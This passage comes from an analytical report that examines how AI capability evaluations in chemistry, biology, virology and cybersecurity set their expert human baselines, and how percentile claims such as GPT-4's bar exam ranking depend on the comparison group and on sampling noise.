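Requiring high agreement is still useful in an expert baseline because it removes many of the questions on which an expert could lose points for a defensible practice. This should raise human scores. But the contested questions may cover much of the practical knowledge that a troubleshooting test is meant to measure, since people who learned a technique in different laboratories often learned it differently.

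Some tests don't use a vote to set the answer key. Liu and colleagues contrast their benchmark with GeneBench, a quantitative biology test whose makers generate the data themselves and check that only one path of analysis leads to the correct result, so the key is correct by construction. This works for statistics on simulated genomes, but nobody can yet simulate a cell culture in enough detail to determine why a real one died.

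## Chemistry and biology tests answered by general panels of PhDs

Matching every question to a specialist in its topic takes a lot of recruiting, which an evaluator can avoid by using a broad baseline. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023, appears to have built two such baselines.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers two private question sets, Chemistry QA and Biology QA. Each has more than 280 open-ended questions about experiment design, the output of computational tools, laboratory techniques and general knowledge of the subject. The experts who answered them averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. AISI first saw a model pass the biology baseline in early 2024 and the chemistry baseline in the third quarter of that year. By late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% above the biology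 experts. AISI described models' knowledge of the two sciences as "well beyond PhD-level expertise".

### Who AISI's experts were

AISI's baseliners held PhDs in "relevant biology or chemistry topics" or were "equivalent professionals". AISI gives the example of someone with four or more years in biosecurity policy. That person may be an expert on how governments oversee dangerous research, but many of the questions concern experiments and laboratory technique, which policy work doesn't teach.

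A few people like that can move an average a good deal. Suppose that three quarters of a biology panel are bench scientists who average 44%, and the rest are policy specialists who average 20%. The panel as a whole averages 38%. A model that scores 61% is then 60% better than the panel, but less than 40% better than the bench scientists. (The split and the two scores are invented, since AISI reports only the overall average.)

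"Relevant" is also vague, since it could mean a doctorate in the exact subject of the question or in any area of biology. At ten minutes each, 280 questions would take one person about 47 hours, so most baseliners probably answered only some of them. If AISI gave people the questions closest to their doctorates, the baseline is partly matched to their expertise and the models' lead is more impressive. If it assigned the questions at random, 38% is roughly what a biologist scores on biology in general.

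### How AISI writes and marks the questions

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (2024), describe the method behind AISI's question sets. They prefer open-ended questions because a model can often answer a multiple-choice question by ruling out the wrong options. Answers are usually 100 to 400 words long. For each question, an expert writes guidance on what counts as correct, partly correct or incorrect. People or AI systems then try the questions over two or three rounds, and the writers revise any that prove hard to mark.

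The all-or-nothing rule that lowers scores on the virology test probably isn't the cause of low scores here, because partly correct answers get their own grade. Disagreement with the answer key could still lower scores, since a language model does most of the marking and, under AISI's sample instructions, must treat the guidance as exhaustive.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen check the automated marks against those of human experts, typically with PhDs. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Their finished question sets usually reach 0.75 to 0.90, which is good agreement. They also check whether the software marks people or particular models more harshly than the human graders do, and had found no sign that it favored its own answers. That check can't detect a preference that the software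 and the human graders share, such as a liking for long, thorough answers. Such a preference would favor models, because they write 400 words as readily as 100, and a scientist paid to answer many questions can't be expected to do the same.

Paying a bonus for each correct answer also led some baseliners to type something short and wrong when a question looked too hard, so they could move on. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how they try to prevent this. They don't give the panel size, the time allowed or the rules on searching the web for the chemistry and biology sets.

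For models, AISI often looks at the share of correct answers among the questions attempted, as well as among all questions. Doing the same for the human participants would help a great deal, because the published baseline fits both a biologist with deep knowledge and large gaps and one who knows a little about everything. If blanks count as zero, a biologist who answers only the half of the questions they know, and scores 76% on that half, averages 38% overall. So does a biologist who attempts every question and earns little more than a third of the marks.

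### What "60% better" means

A model that does 60% better than a 38% expert baseline scores about 61% (38 × 1.6). It leads the experts by 23 percentage points but still misses nearly two in every five marks. A reader could mistake the "60%" for the model's score, its lead in percentage points, or the share of experts it beats. Only the first reading is close to correct.

| AISI question set | Expert baseline | Largest lead AISI states | Model score this implies | Lead that a perfect score would give |
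|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 38% | up to 60% | about 61% | 163% |
| Chemistry | 48% | – | – | 108% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | almost 90% | about 83% | 127% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | – | – | 163% |

A model's relative lead grows as the experts' baseline score falls. A model that scored 61% on both main sets would be 23 points, or 60%, above the biologists but only 27% above the chemists. If the biologists had scored 70%, the same 23-point lead would have been a gain of 33%. Anything that lowers the experts' scores, including a panel with the wrong background, therefore inflates the relative lead by both widening the gap in points and shrinking the number the gap is divided by.

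A model can also beat the experts' average without beating most of the experts. If seven experts in ten score 50% and the other three score 10%, their average is 38%. A model that scores 45% is above that average but below seven of the ten experts. Something like this could have happened in early 2024, when a model first passed the biology baseline.

It is much less likely at 61%. If no expert scored below 15%, at most half could have reached 61% while the average stayed at 38%, and for half to do so, all the others would have had to score exactly 15%. So the best model very probably outscored most of AISI's biology panel. AISI could settle this by publishing the spread of the experts' scores.

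The 60% lead is also a mismatched comparison, between the best of many models and the average person. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen adjust their prompts for each model to find the most that a skilled user could get out of it. This makes sense for a safety test, since an attacker would pick the best model available and learn how to use it. But the natural human counterpart would be the best expert on the panel, with plenty of time and the internet.

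### Troubleshooting experiments

AISI reports a larger lead, "up to 90%", for advice on experiments that have gone wrong. The questions come from the same two sets, and AISI's chart labels the baseline "PhD", so the experts were probably the same general panel. Nothing suggests that AISI picked them for skill at troubleshooting.

The PhDs averaged 44% on biology troubleshooting and 38% on chemistry troubleshooting. AISI reports that the best model scored almost 90% higher than the 44% baseline, which puts it at about 83%. This result is harder to discount than the 61%, because a model that scored 83% in every niche would beat even a specialist who scored 70% in their own.

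Biologists scored higher on troubleshooting than on their question set as a whole, so they must have scored below 38% on the remaining questions. Chemists scored lower on troubleshooting than on their full set. Perhaps the biologists had more lab experience, or the biology problems happened to be easier. Without the panel sizes, it's hard to tell whether the difference is just chance.

AISI ran another troubleshooting test with images. Its questions imitate those a novice would ask while following a protocol, such as how to identify colonies in a petri dish. Expert baselines on the three tasks were 42%, 48% and 64%, and in the second quarter of 2025 a model exceeded two of these baselines. AISI says that until shortly before then, models gave far worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant lab would. Such a student is a matched expert and probably the person a novice would ask, so it would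 be useful to know whether the experts who set the baselines had similarly relevant experience.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions about the main question sets that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

### ChemBench and its 19 chemists

ChemBench, a test from Friedrich Schiller University Jena, also compares models with a general panel, in a study published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. Körner's announcement for the university, *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, describes more than 2,700 questions based on typical chemistry curricula, in fields from organic to analytical chemistry. The panel consisted of 19 "experienced experts".

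The group's leader describes the panel differently in *Behind the ChemBench Paper*. He and his team worked in a chemistry department and invited colleagues to take part, and he writes that many models outperform "the chemistry PhD students in our study". Both descriptions may be fair, since someone three years into a doctorate has plenty of experience, but a reader who sees "experienced experts" probably doesn't picture a graduate student.

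For part of the study, the chemists could use Google and chemistry software, while the models answered without either. The team also tested two AI agents that had tools, but they did worse than the best models. The questions stored molecules as lines of text, which most chemists find awkward to read, so the team built a website that drew the structures. These advantages for the chemists make the models' lead more convincing than it would have been under equal conditions.

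According to *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, Chemistry World's report on the preprint, models did better than the chemists in every topic but could not apply chemical reasoning reliably or judge their own performance. The group leader later made the slightly more modest claim that leading models beat people on "significant portions" of the test. Körner reports that models did best on textbook-type questions. They struggled more to interpret chemical structures, for example when predicting an NMR spectrum, the pattern a molecule produces when chemists probe it with a magnetic field and radio waves. On these questions, models sometimes made basic errors with great confidence, while the chemists hesitated and questioned their own conclusions.

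Neither Körner nor the group leader describes any attempt to test the chemists on their own specialties. An organic chemist may not have thought about some parts of analytical chemistry since their final exams. The group leader wonders what such questions are for if models do so well on "the same exams we give students". Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen consider "exam-like" questions a common flaw in tests of this kind, because real users rarely ask them. On an exam that covers the whole curriculum, a student who revised last month may well beat a professor. A model could outscore all 19 chemists and still do worse than each of them on questions about the reactions they run every week.

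ChemBench's results for models are also dated. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) wrote 816 questions on organic chemistry, most of them requiring a short written answer about the structure or behaviour of molecules. Models without step-by-step reasoning got 3% to 7% right, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, got 50% to 57% without outside tools. The weakness with chemical structures seen in the ChemBench models may therefore be much smaller in newer ones.

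### Tests whose human score is missing or out of date

LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology tasks from 2024, used multiple-choice questions. The human average on one part, ProtocolQA, was 79% according to AI Frontiers, about twice AISI's biology baseline. The format probably explains some of the difference, since a biologist who couldn't name the fault in a protocol may recognize it in a list. Models have also passed the human level on LAB-Bench's cloning scenarios, which ask how to cut, join and copy pieces of DNA, but *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning that the human evaluation on those questions had caveats.

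Laurent and colleagues' new version of the test has more than 1,900 tasks and mostly drops the answer options. People who held PhDs or were working towards them wrote many of the questions. Models scored between 26 and 46 percentage points lower than on the original. The main results compare models with one another and with the older test, but include no human baseline. The old human scores can't serve as a baseline for the new version, because biologists would presumably find its questions harder too.

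Scale AI built DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026, with a US government centre for AI standards. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and models generally get about half of them right, with the best at about 67%. FedScoop reports no score for chemists, so the expert baseline is missing here too. AISI's 48% can't fill in for it, because AISI's chemists answered different questions.

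### Breadth and what it is worth

One person is almost certain to score lower on a test of broad knowledge than a system trained on much of the published literature. The advantage of breadth was already visible in a much narrower kind of model. *A graph-convolutional neural network model for the prediction of chemical reactivity* describes a program that predicts the products of chemical reactions. Eleven people, from graduate students to professors, wrote down the likely products of 80 reactions, and the program did about as well as an expert chemist. Its developers call this a small-scale, qualitative comparison. They attribute the result to the program's ability to draw on huge amounts of earlier work, whereas most people may remember only the most common types of reaction.

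They also sorted the 80 reactions into eight groups by rarity, a useful practice for other evaluators to copy. A model that beats experts on common reactions may be better at chemistry than they are, but one that beats them only on rare reactions does so because it was trained on more text than they have read.

Breadth is still worth testing separately, because a laboratory project seldom stays within one specialty. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen suggest questions that combine several fields of research, since a sophisticated user might plausibly ask them. Someone working in secret also can't consult specialist colleagues, so a model that gives fairly good answers across many fields could be more useful to that person than to an ordinary scientist.

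A rough calculation suggests how much more. Suppose a project has five steps, each from a different niche, and all must go right. Suppose also that a test score equals the chance of getting a step right. A lone specialist who scores 70% in their own niche and 20% elsewhere, as in the earlier example of ten experts, completes the project 0.1% of the time. Someone who relies on a model that scores 61% in every niche completes it 8% of the time, and a team of five specialists 17% of the time. People can repeat a failed step, so the true chances would all be higher. In this example, the person using the model succeeds far more often than the lone specialist, but only half as often as the team.

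The AISI and ChemBench baselines compare the model with a single specialist. Evaluators could use existing answers to estimate how a team of specialists would score, by counting for each question only the answer from the panel member with the closest specialty.

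## Cyber tests: specialisms, competitions and years of experience

Computer security has specialisms, just as biology does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) sorts its hacking challenges into four named categories and a miscellaneous one. Web exploitation involves attacking websites and the software behind them. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does by examining it, usually without its source code. Binary exploitation means using mistakes in a compiled program to take control of it. Cryptography challenges involve exploiting weaknesses in how a system encrypts or signs data.

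A security professional can fail outside their niche because each niche draws on different knowledge. Breaking encryption may require abstract algebra, which is little use for attacking a badly built shopping site, and someone who has tested shopping sites for ten years may never have read machine code.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports how ten professionals rated themselves from 0 (no experience) to 10 (global expert). Their ratings averaged 7.4 for web exploitation, 4.9 each for reverse engineering and binary exploitation, and 4.2 for cryptography, where nobody claimed more than a 6. One of them, who runs a penetration-testing firm, which attacks clients' systems to find weaknesses before criminals do, gave themselves 8 for web exploitation and 2 for reverse engineering. Self-ratings are rough,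 but these ten would probably set a high baseline on web challenges and a low one on cryptography.

Evaluators have defined a cyber expert by estimated years of experience or by rank in open competitions, or have hired professionals. The first two approaches rely heavily on capture-the-flag exercises.

### Capture-the-flag competitions

In a capture-the-flag competition, or CTF, teams race to find hidden strings of text called flags. In the common "Jeopardy" format, the organisers publish separate challenges sorted by category, and a team earns points for each flag it submits. Events last a day or more, and many are open to anyone.

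In a capture-the-flag competition, a computer can check each flag instantly, so the disputes over answer keys that complicate virology tests hardly arise. Teams can also pool specialisms, for example by giving the cryptography challenge to a cryptographer. A strong team's score is therefore closer to what a panel of specialists could achieve together than to the individual scores used as baselines in biology. But entrants sign up without being recruited or vetted, and they range from beginners to people who compete almost professionally.

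### Years of experience as a label

AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels, from novice to expert, by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. Two years later, the best models completed half of them, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

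AISI publishes human scores for its chemistry and biology questions but not for its cyber results. "Expert-level" is a judgement about the task, so readers can't tell from it how many people with ten years' experience would succeed. Perhaps most specialists in the right niche would complete the task, but few veterans from other niches would. A model that completed it would then have matched the specialists. That is a smaller achievement than "ten years of experience" suggests if the specialists find the task routine, and a larger one if even they often fail.

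OpenAI reports that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of attempts at AISI's expert-level tasks. It solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. Those last two scores and their published margins of error match what a set of 21 tasks would produce if GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. The set is therefore small, so the difficulty label on each task has a large effect on the scores.

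OpenAI's own labels are "high school", "collegiate" and "professional", and one in-house security expert decides which applies. Collegiate and professional challenges must involve at least two linked steps and must not yield to a textbook example. GPT-5.5 did so well on the professional set that OpenAI considers it saturated, meaning that it can no longer measure improvement. However, OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and it reports no score for professionals. (It also uses publicly available challenges, so a model may have seen some of the solutions in training.)

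The security company Irregular uses a similar scale. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models went from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn on the "hard" tier, which is meant to require advanced or expert skills. Irregular also tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI and found that it sometimes completed tasks that call for "niche knowledge which most expert cyber operators would not possess". This helps people who lack that knowledge, but almost any specialist also knows things that most experts don't, because most experts work in other niches.

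Evaluators can still use these scales to track progress on a fixed set of tasks, and faulty labels could not easily explain a rise from near zero to 60%. The labels matter more when a reader takes the result to mean that a model matches a particular kind of person, such as "a hacker with ten years' experience".

### CyberMetric and its 30 volunteers

*CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024), a question-based test, provides some evidence on whether years of experience predict scores. Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 10,000 multiple-choice questions from standards, books and research papers. They then gave 80 questions to 30 volunteers, recruited through their own social networks and at universities, research institutions and large consulting firms. The volunteers were supposed to answer from memory, which takes an expert 40 to 60 minutes.

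At one point the paper calls them "30 human experts", but 11 had no experience in security. The other 19 counted as "experienced", which required only one year of experience.

| Experience in security | People | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 47% | 21–64% |
| 1–5 years | 10 | 70% | 54–88% |
| 5–10 years | 4 | 76% | 71–83% |
| More than 10 years | 5 | 86% | 83–89% |
| None, but used GPT-3.5 | 2 | 86% | 84–88% |

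(The averages are worked out from the individual scores. Tihanyi and colleagues give 72% as the average for the 19 experienced people, but their listed scores average 75%.)

Experience clearly helped on average, although one person with under five years of it tied for second place. The bottom row was unplanned and shows two beginners who used a chatbot. Tihanyi and colleagues noticed their suspiciously high scores, found that 92% of their wrong answers matched GPT-3.5's, and disqualified them. With the chatbot's help, they had scored about the same as people with more than ten years in the field.

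GPT-4o scored 96%, above all the humans. That is a fair result for general security knowledge without reference books, but it is weak evidence of hacking skill. Only a tenth of the questions in the full set cover penetration testing, while many concern compliance, governance and official guidelines. One of the questions people found hardest was which document contains the recommendation on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a working specialist would look up. Even Zephyr-7B, the small model that scored 43% on WMDP's computer security questions, got 81% here, more than the average experienced volunteer.

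### Rank among competitors

Competitions supply far more people than any evaluator could hire. In March 2025 Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking abilities, ran AI tracks at two events with the training platform Hack The Box. *AI vs. Humans* had 20 challenges over 48 hours, and the larger *Cyber Apocalypse* drew 18,369 players over several days. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the best AI team finished in the top 5% of the first event and the top 10% of the second.

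Later that year Palisade entered GPT-5 in three other competitions. GPT-5 did best in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's hardest events, where it finished 25th. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) conclude that publicly available AI "now outperforms 93% of human experts in elite cybersecurity competitions".

The percentages depend on which teams one counts. Many teams register and then never solve a challenge, perhaps because they never try.

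| | *AI vs. Humans* | *Cyber Apocalypse* | ASIS CTF qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the best AI entry | 20th | 859th | 25th |
| Teams that registered | 403 | 8,129 | 715 |
| Teams that solved at least one challenge | 158 | 3,994 | 368 |
| Share beaten, of all registered teams | 95% | 89% | 97% |
| Share beaten, of teams that solved something | 87% | 78% | 93% |
| Share beaten, of the top tenth of those teams | 0% | 0% | 32% |

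The last row, which compares the AI entries with the best tenth of active teams, is the most informative. In March 2025, the AI entries beat none of these teams. A few months later, GPT-5 beat about a third of such teams at a harder event, which is a much stronger result than the change from 95% to 97% suggests.

Reworr and colleagues use the stricter count for their 93%, but a team that has solved one challenge isn't necessarily a team of experts. On the other hand, beating a team can be harder than beating one person, depending on the team's size. Teams at *Cyber Apocalypse* averaged only 2.3 registered players, too few to have a specialist in every category.

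Even the median entrant's score can be easy to beat. According to *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 final of CSAW, a student-oriented competition, but scored zero on the 2023 challenges.

An AI's result in a competition depends as much on the challenges as on its rivals. *AI vs. Humans* contained only cryptography and reverse engineering, because Palisade wanted challenges that an AI could solve without contacting another machine. Palisade also set the difficulty so that one of its own agents (AI systems that work through a task with tools) would solve about half of them. At *Cyber Apocalypse*, about two-thirds of the challenges required contact with another machine, and Palisade hadn't built its software for that. Its Claude Code agent finished 21st at *AI vs. Humans* and 2,496th at *Cyber Apocalypse*.

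Rank also depends on when it is recorded. Alias Robotics built CAI, the best-placed agent at both events. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the company reports that CAI ranked 22nd at *Cyber Apocalypse* after three hours, in the top 0.3% of registered teams. CAI stopped then, while the human teams continued for days, and it finished 859th. Both ranks are accurate, but the early one measures speed against people who may not have started yet, and the final one compares three hours of work with several days of it.

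Solving times have the same problem. On one ASIS cryptography challenge, GPT-5 took 35 minutes, the fastest team took 25 minutes, and the median successful team took nearly six hours. The clock started when the organisers published the challenge, so the median time includes sleep, meals and work on other challenges.

Petrov and Volkov recognised that "expert" was undefined here. They estimated that a model had a 50% chance of solving a challenge that took the median participant about an hour. When they repeated the calculation with different cut-offs for who counted as an expert, the estimates stayed within the same order of magnitude. Estimates of task length may therefore depend less than ranks do on which people the model is compared with.

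Future competitions will make poorer baselines because human teams now use AI too, so a percentile will compare an AI with people who partly rely on another AI. Reworr and colleagues saw at least a quarter of participants using AI at one event. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), which compared human teams with four autonomous agents on new challenges, found that teams gave their AI assistants larger pieces of work as the competition went on.

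A high rank is also becoming a less reliable sign of expertise. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with some security background struggled with RAND's harder challenges, even with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. It says people without security expertise can now solve all of those challenges by using AI agents.

### Ten professionals on one network

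Lin and colleagues hired ten professional testers to look for weaknesses in a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and paid them a flat fee of $2,000 each. The testers had access for four days and worked for up to ten hours, whereas a commercial test usually takes one to two weeks.

The testers' credentials are unusually well documented. Seven of the ten had discovered flaws listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and most held professional certificates. All ten found at least one critical weakness, so the group was competent.

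The researchers also built ARTEMIS, a scaffold (software that lets language models plan, use tools and delegate subtasks). They scored the first ten hours of its work on the same network and ran several existing scaffolds for comparison.

| Scaffold | Models | Testers it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | a mix from three companies | 9 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 2 of 10 |
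| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5 therefore outperformed half, a fifth or none of the professionals, depending on the software around it. A claim such as "the model beats most experts" leaves out that software, which mattered as much here as the choice of experts.

Some margins were small. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 beat its fifth tester by 53.2 points to 53.0. The stronger version beat the third-placed tester by 5.2 points, and that tester's findings were worth 11 points each on average, so one more typical finding from that tester would have reversed the order. The stronger version's high placing doesn't depend on the exact scoring formula, though, since it came second on the severity of its findings, third on their technical complexity and third on the number of valid ones.

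A weakness in a real network has no fixed point value, unlike a flag in a competition. Lin and colleagues scored each weakness by adding its severity and complexity scores, and took points off when someone confirmed it without exploiting it. The testers had written instructions to work as they normally would and give the client the best value, while ARTEMIS's prompt was to "find, exploit, and log" everything it could. One tester tied for the most valid findings and had the highest total for severity, but finished below ARTEMIS. The complexity score implies that this tester confirmed most of the weaknesses without exploiting them, which a client might well have preferred.

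The best human and AI results also came from different places. Eight testers found a serious weakness that they could reach only through a graphical interface, which both versions of ARTEMIS missed. Both versions got into an outdated server that no tester managed to open in a browser. Most weaknesses turned up in only one or two people's reports, and together the ten testers found 49 different ones, compared with 9 valid findings for the better version of ARTEMIS. The AI outscored nine individuals, but as a group they found over five times as much. (They also cost $20,000.)

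Readers can also confuse the two versions' costs. Lin and colleagues note that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version beat five testers, while the version that beat nine cost $59 an hour.

ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025, and newer ones would probably place higher. The network was easier to attack than a defended one, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked.

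### Matching tasks to specialists

No cyber test appears to have a published baseline that matches experts to tasks in their specialism. Lin and colleagues knew their testers' strengths but gave everyone the same network, and CyberMetric's volunteers all answered the same 80 questions. CTF players partly match themselves to challenges when they divide up the work, but the team's score still covers every category.

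The nearest to an exception is a 2026 study by Lyptus Research, a small AI safety group. Its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered security professionals "tasks matched to your skills", but an advertisement is weak evidence of how Lyptus assigned the tasks.

Ten professionals took part. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models tested succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. Experts' specialisms need to match the tasks in this kind of measurement too, because a web specialist will take longer than a cryptographer on a cryptography task. Timing the wrong specialists makes tasks look longer, and so makes the models that complete them look more capable.

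A matched study also needs more people. Dividing ten experts among four specialisms leaves two or three for each, and fewer for any one task. *Think Fast* (2026), a later study that reuses Lyptus's timings, includes 127 short command-writing tasks, but only 36 of them have measured expert times.

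## What a percentile among experts measures

In hacking competitions, an AI's rank depended heavily on which teams one counted. Biology evaluators choose the experts they compare an AI against. SecureBio, for instance, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, with each virologist answering questions from their own area. Even with chosen experts, the reliability of that figure depends partly on how many virologists took part and how precisely the test measured each of them.

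A percentile claim is a count of wins. The evaluator compares the model with each member of the reference group, counts the people it beats, and divides by the size of the group. For *N* experts,

percentile = 100 × (number of experts for whom *m* > *h*) / *N*,

where *h* is the expert's score and *m* is the model's score on the same questions. In a broad baseline *m* never changes. In a matched one, the evaluator has to work out the model's score again for each expert's subset.

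A matched percentile therefore can't be calculated from overall scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio's panel had 36 virologists and that the one at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the whole test, which would place it above that virologist. Yet SecureBio puts the model at the 75th percentile, presumably because it did worse on some virologists' subsets than on the whole test, or tied with one of them.

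The gap here is only about one person, but OpenAI routinely makes the cruder comparison. It rounds the 30.8% to 31%, treats that as the score of an 80th-percentile expert, and checks whether a model's score on the whole test exceeds it.

### Percentiles and pass marks

In 1963 the psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished two ways to interpret a test score. A norm-referenced score, such as a percentile, compares the test-taker with other people, while a criterion-referenced score compares them with a fixed standard. A driving test is criterion-referenced because the examiner should pass everyone who can drive safely, even if that is everyone who takes it.

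A test-taker can have a high percentile and still fall short of a fixed standard. The best swimmer in a class of beginners, for example, may still be unsafe in deep water. On the virology test, o3 outscored nearly everyone on the panel while answering only 43.8% of the questions correctly. Judging whether that is enough to help somebody do harm requires a criterion-referenced measure, because a percentile only compares o3 with the panel.

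A percentile also can't show further improvement once a model has outscored every expert on the panel. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that GPT-5.6 Sol did this on each of the organisation's knowledge tests. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, therefore couldn't reach a higher percentile, although SecureBio measured a rise on the virology test from 53.5% to 57.8%.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

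The best-documented dispute over a model's percentile concerns the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half of the exam is multiple choice and half is essays. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated version with a score around the top 10% of test-takers.

OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the exam's administrators don't publish official percentiles. Martínez (2024) looked for a source in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, and the closest match was a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam. The chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4's reported score was 298.

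Martínez kept GPT-4's bar exam score fixed and compared it with different groups of test-takers. February test-takers are a poor comparison group because most of them are retaking the exam after failing in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
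| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | about 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from charts of Illinois results. For the other two, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average for first-time candidates from official data, and estimated the spread from New York's pass rate. These rows are therefore estimates, though reasonable ones. (His abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam in the last row. In his own conversion table, 48th belongs to a score of 300, and 298 comes out at about 45th.)

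The last drop, from 62% to 45%, comes from excluding candidates who failed the exam. Among every 100 first-time candidates, GPT-4 beats 62, but about 31 of those failed. Among the roughly 69 who passed, it beats 31, or 45%. GPT-4's score of 298 can therefore be described as better than 90% of test-takers or worse than most newly qualified lawyers, depending on the comparison group.

GPT-4's score depended on the prompt. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, first with a bare instruction to answer the question and then with a fuller prompt that included worked examples. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with the bare instruction and 79.5% with the fuller prompt, which moved it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among candidates who passed. Scores cluster in the middle of a distribution, so a few more points there can raise a test-taker's percentile a lot.

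GPT-4's essay results were even less certain. The researchers who ran the original simulation were trained lawyers, but they marked the essays against sample answers without the official marking guides, and they didn't initially hide which essays came from the model. If they were 9 points too generous, GPT-4's essay percentile among July candidates falls from the 48th to the 31st.

Those researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. They mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote to an early draft, and most of their paper compares GPT-4's score with the average candidate's and with the pass mark. Those comparisons are much more reliable. The most common pass mark is 270, and GPT-4 would have fallen below it only if its essay marks were far too high. "GPT-4 passed the bar exam" is a criterion-referenced claim, so it stays true whichever candidates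 one counts.

The 94% for virology would fall only slightly with a similar change of reference group. If one removed the weakest 31% of the 36 virologists, as Martínez in effect did with the candidates who failed, o3 would still beat 23 of the remaining 25, or 92%. A percentile close to 100 is affected more by adding strong members than by removing weak ones. Adding 12 specialists whom o3 couldn't beat to the original 36 would lower it to 71%.

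### Thirty-six virologists

Beating 34 of 36 people means beating 94.4% of them. SecureBio's other percentiles also fit a panel of 36. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81st percentile corresponds to beating 29 people, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 75th corresponds to beating 27.

With only 36 virologists on the panel, o3's result depends partly on who happened to join. Suppose the 36 were a random sample from a large population of similar virologists. For 34 wins out of 36, the standard exact method gives a 95% interval of 81% to 99% for the share of that population o3 outperforms. So o3 might outperform only four in five such virologists or nearly all of them, but in either case it outperforms most.

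A smaller panel would have left much more doubt. The confidence interval runs from 68% to almost 100% for 14 wins out of 15, and from 84% to 98% for 56 out of 60. Even if a model beats all 36 virologists, the interval is 90% to 100%, so up to one in ten of their peers could still be better than the model.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. SecureBio did not choose its virologists at random, and no formula can correct for systematic differences between its panel and the profession. By contrast, sampling error hardly mattered for GPT-4's bar exam percentile, because thousands of people take the exam. That percentile fell by 45 points because the comparison group changed.

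### How short subsets blur the count

The formula treats each expert's score as exact, but an expert who answers only a few questions may do much better or worse than usual by chance. Suppose every expert would get 22% right in the long run and the model would get 44%. A perfect measurement would then put the model at the 100th percentile.

If each expert answers ten questions, they get about two right on average, but about one in six gets four or more. The model's score varies too. If all these outcomes are independent, the model beats a given expert 80% of the time, ties 11% of the time and loses 9% of the time, so its reported percentile would be around the 80th. With 20 questions each, it would beat a given expert about 91% of the time, and with 30, about 96%.

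The noise from short question subsets usually pulls a percentile towards the middle. If a model and all the experts had the same underlying accuracy of 22%, the model would strictly beat 39% of the experts on ten questions, because so many comparisons would end in a tie. Short subsets are therefore a poor explanation for o3's 94%, and more probably hid part of its lead.

The percentile also changes if an evaluator averages many runs of the model while each expert takes the test once. If the model averages 4.4 points out of ten, it beats every expert who scores four or less, which is 95% of them. The reported percentile rises from 80 to 95 without any change in the model's or the experts' knowledge.

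Short subsets of questions also make experts look more different from one another than they are. In a panel of identical experts who each answer ten questions at a true rate of 22%, the 80th-percentile score is 30%, almost the same as the 31% that OpenAI uses as its virology threshold. An expert who scores 30% in that panel is no more skilled than the others and scored higher by chance. How far this applies to the real panel depends on how many questions each virologist answered, since longer subsets reflect real differences in skill more accurately.

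### Median, 80th percentile and consensus

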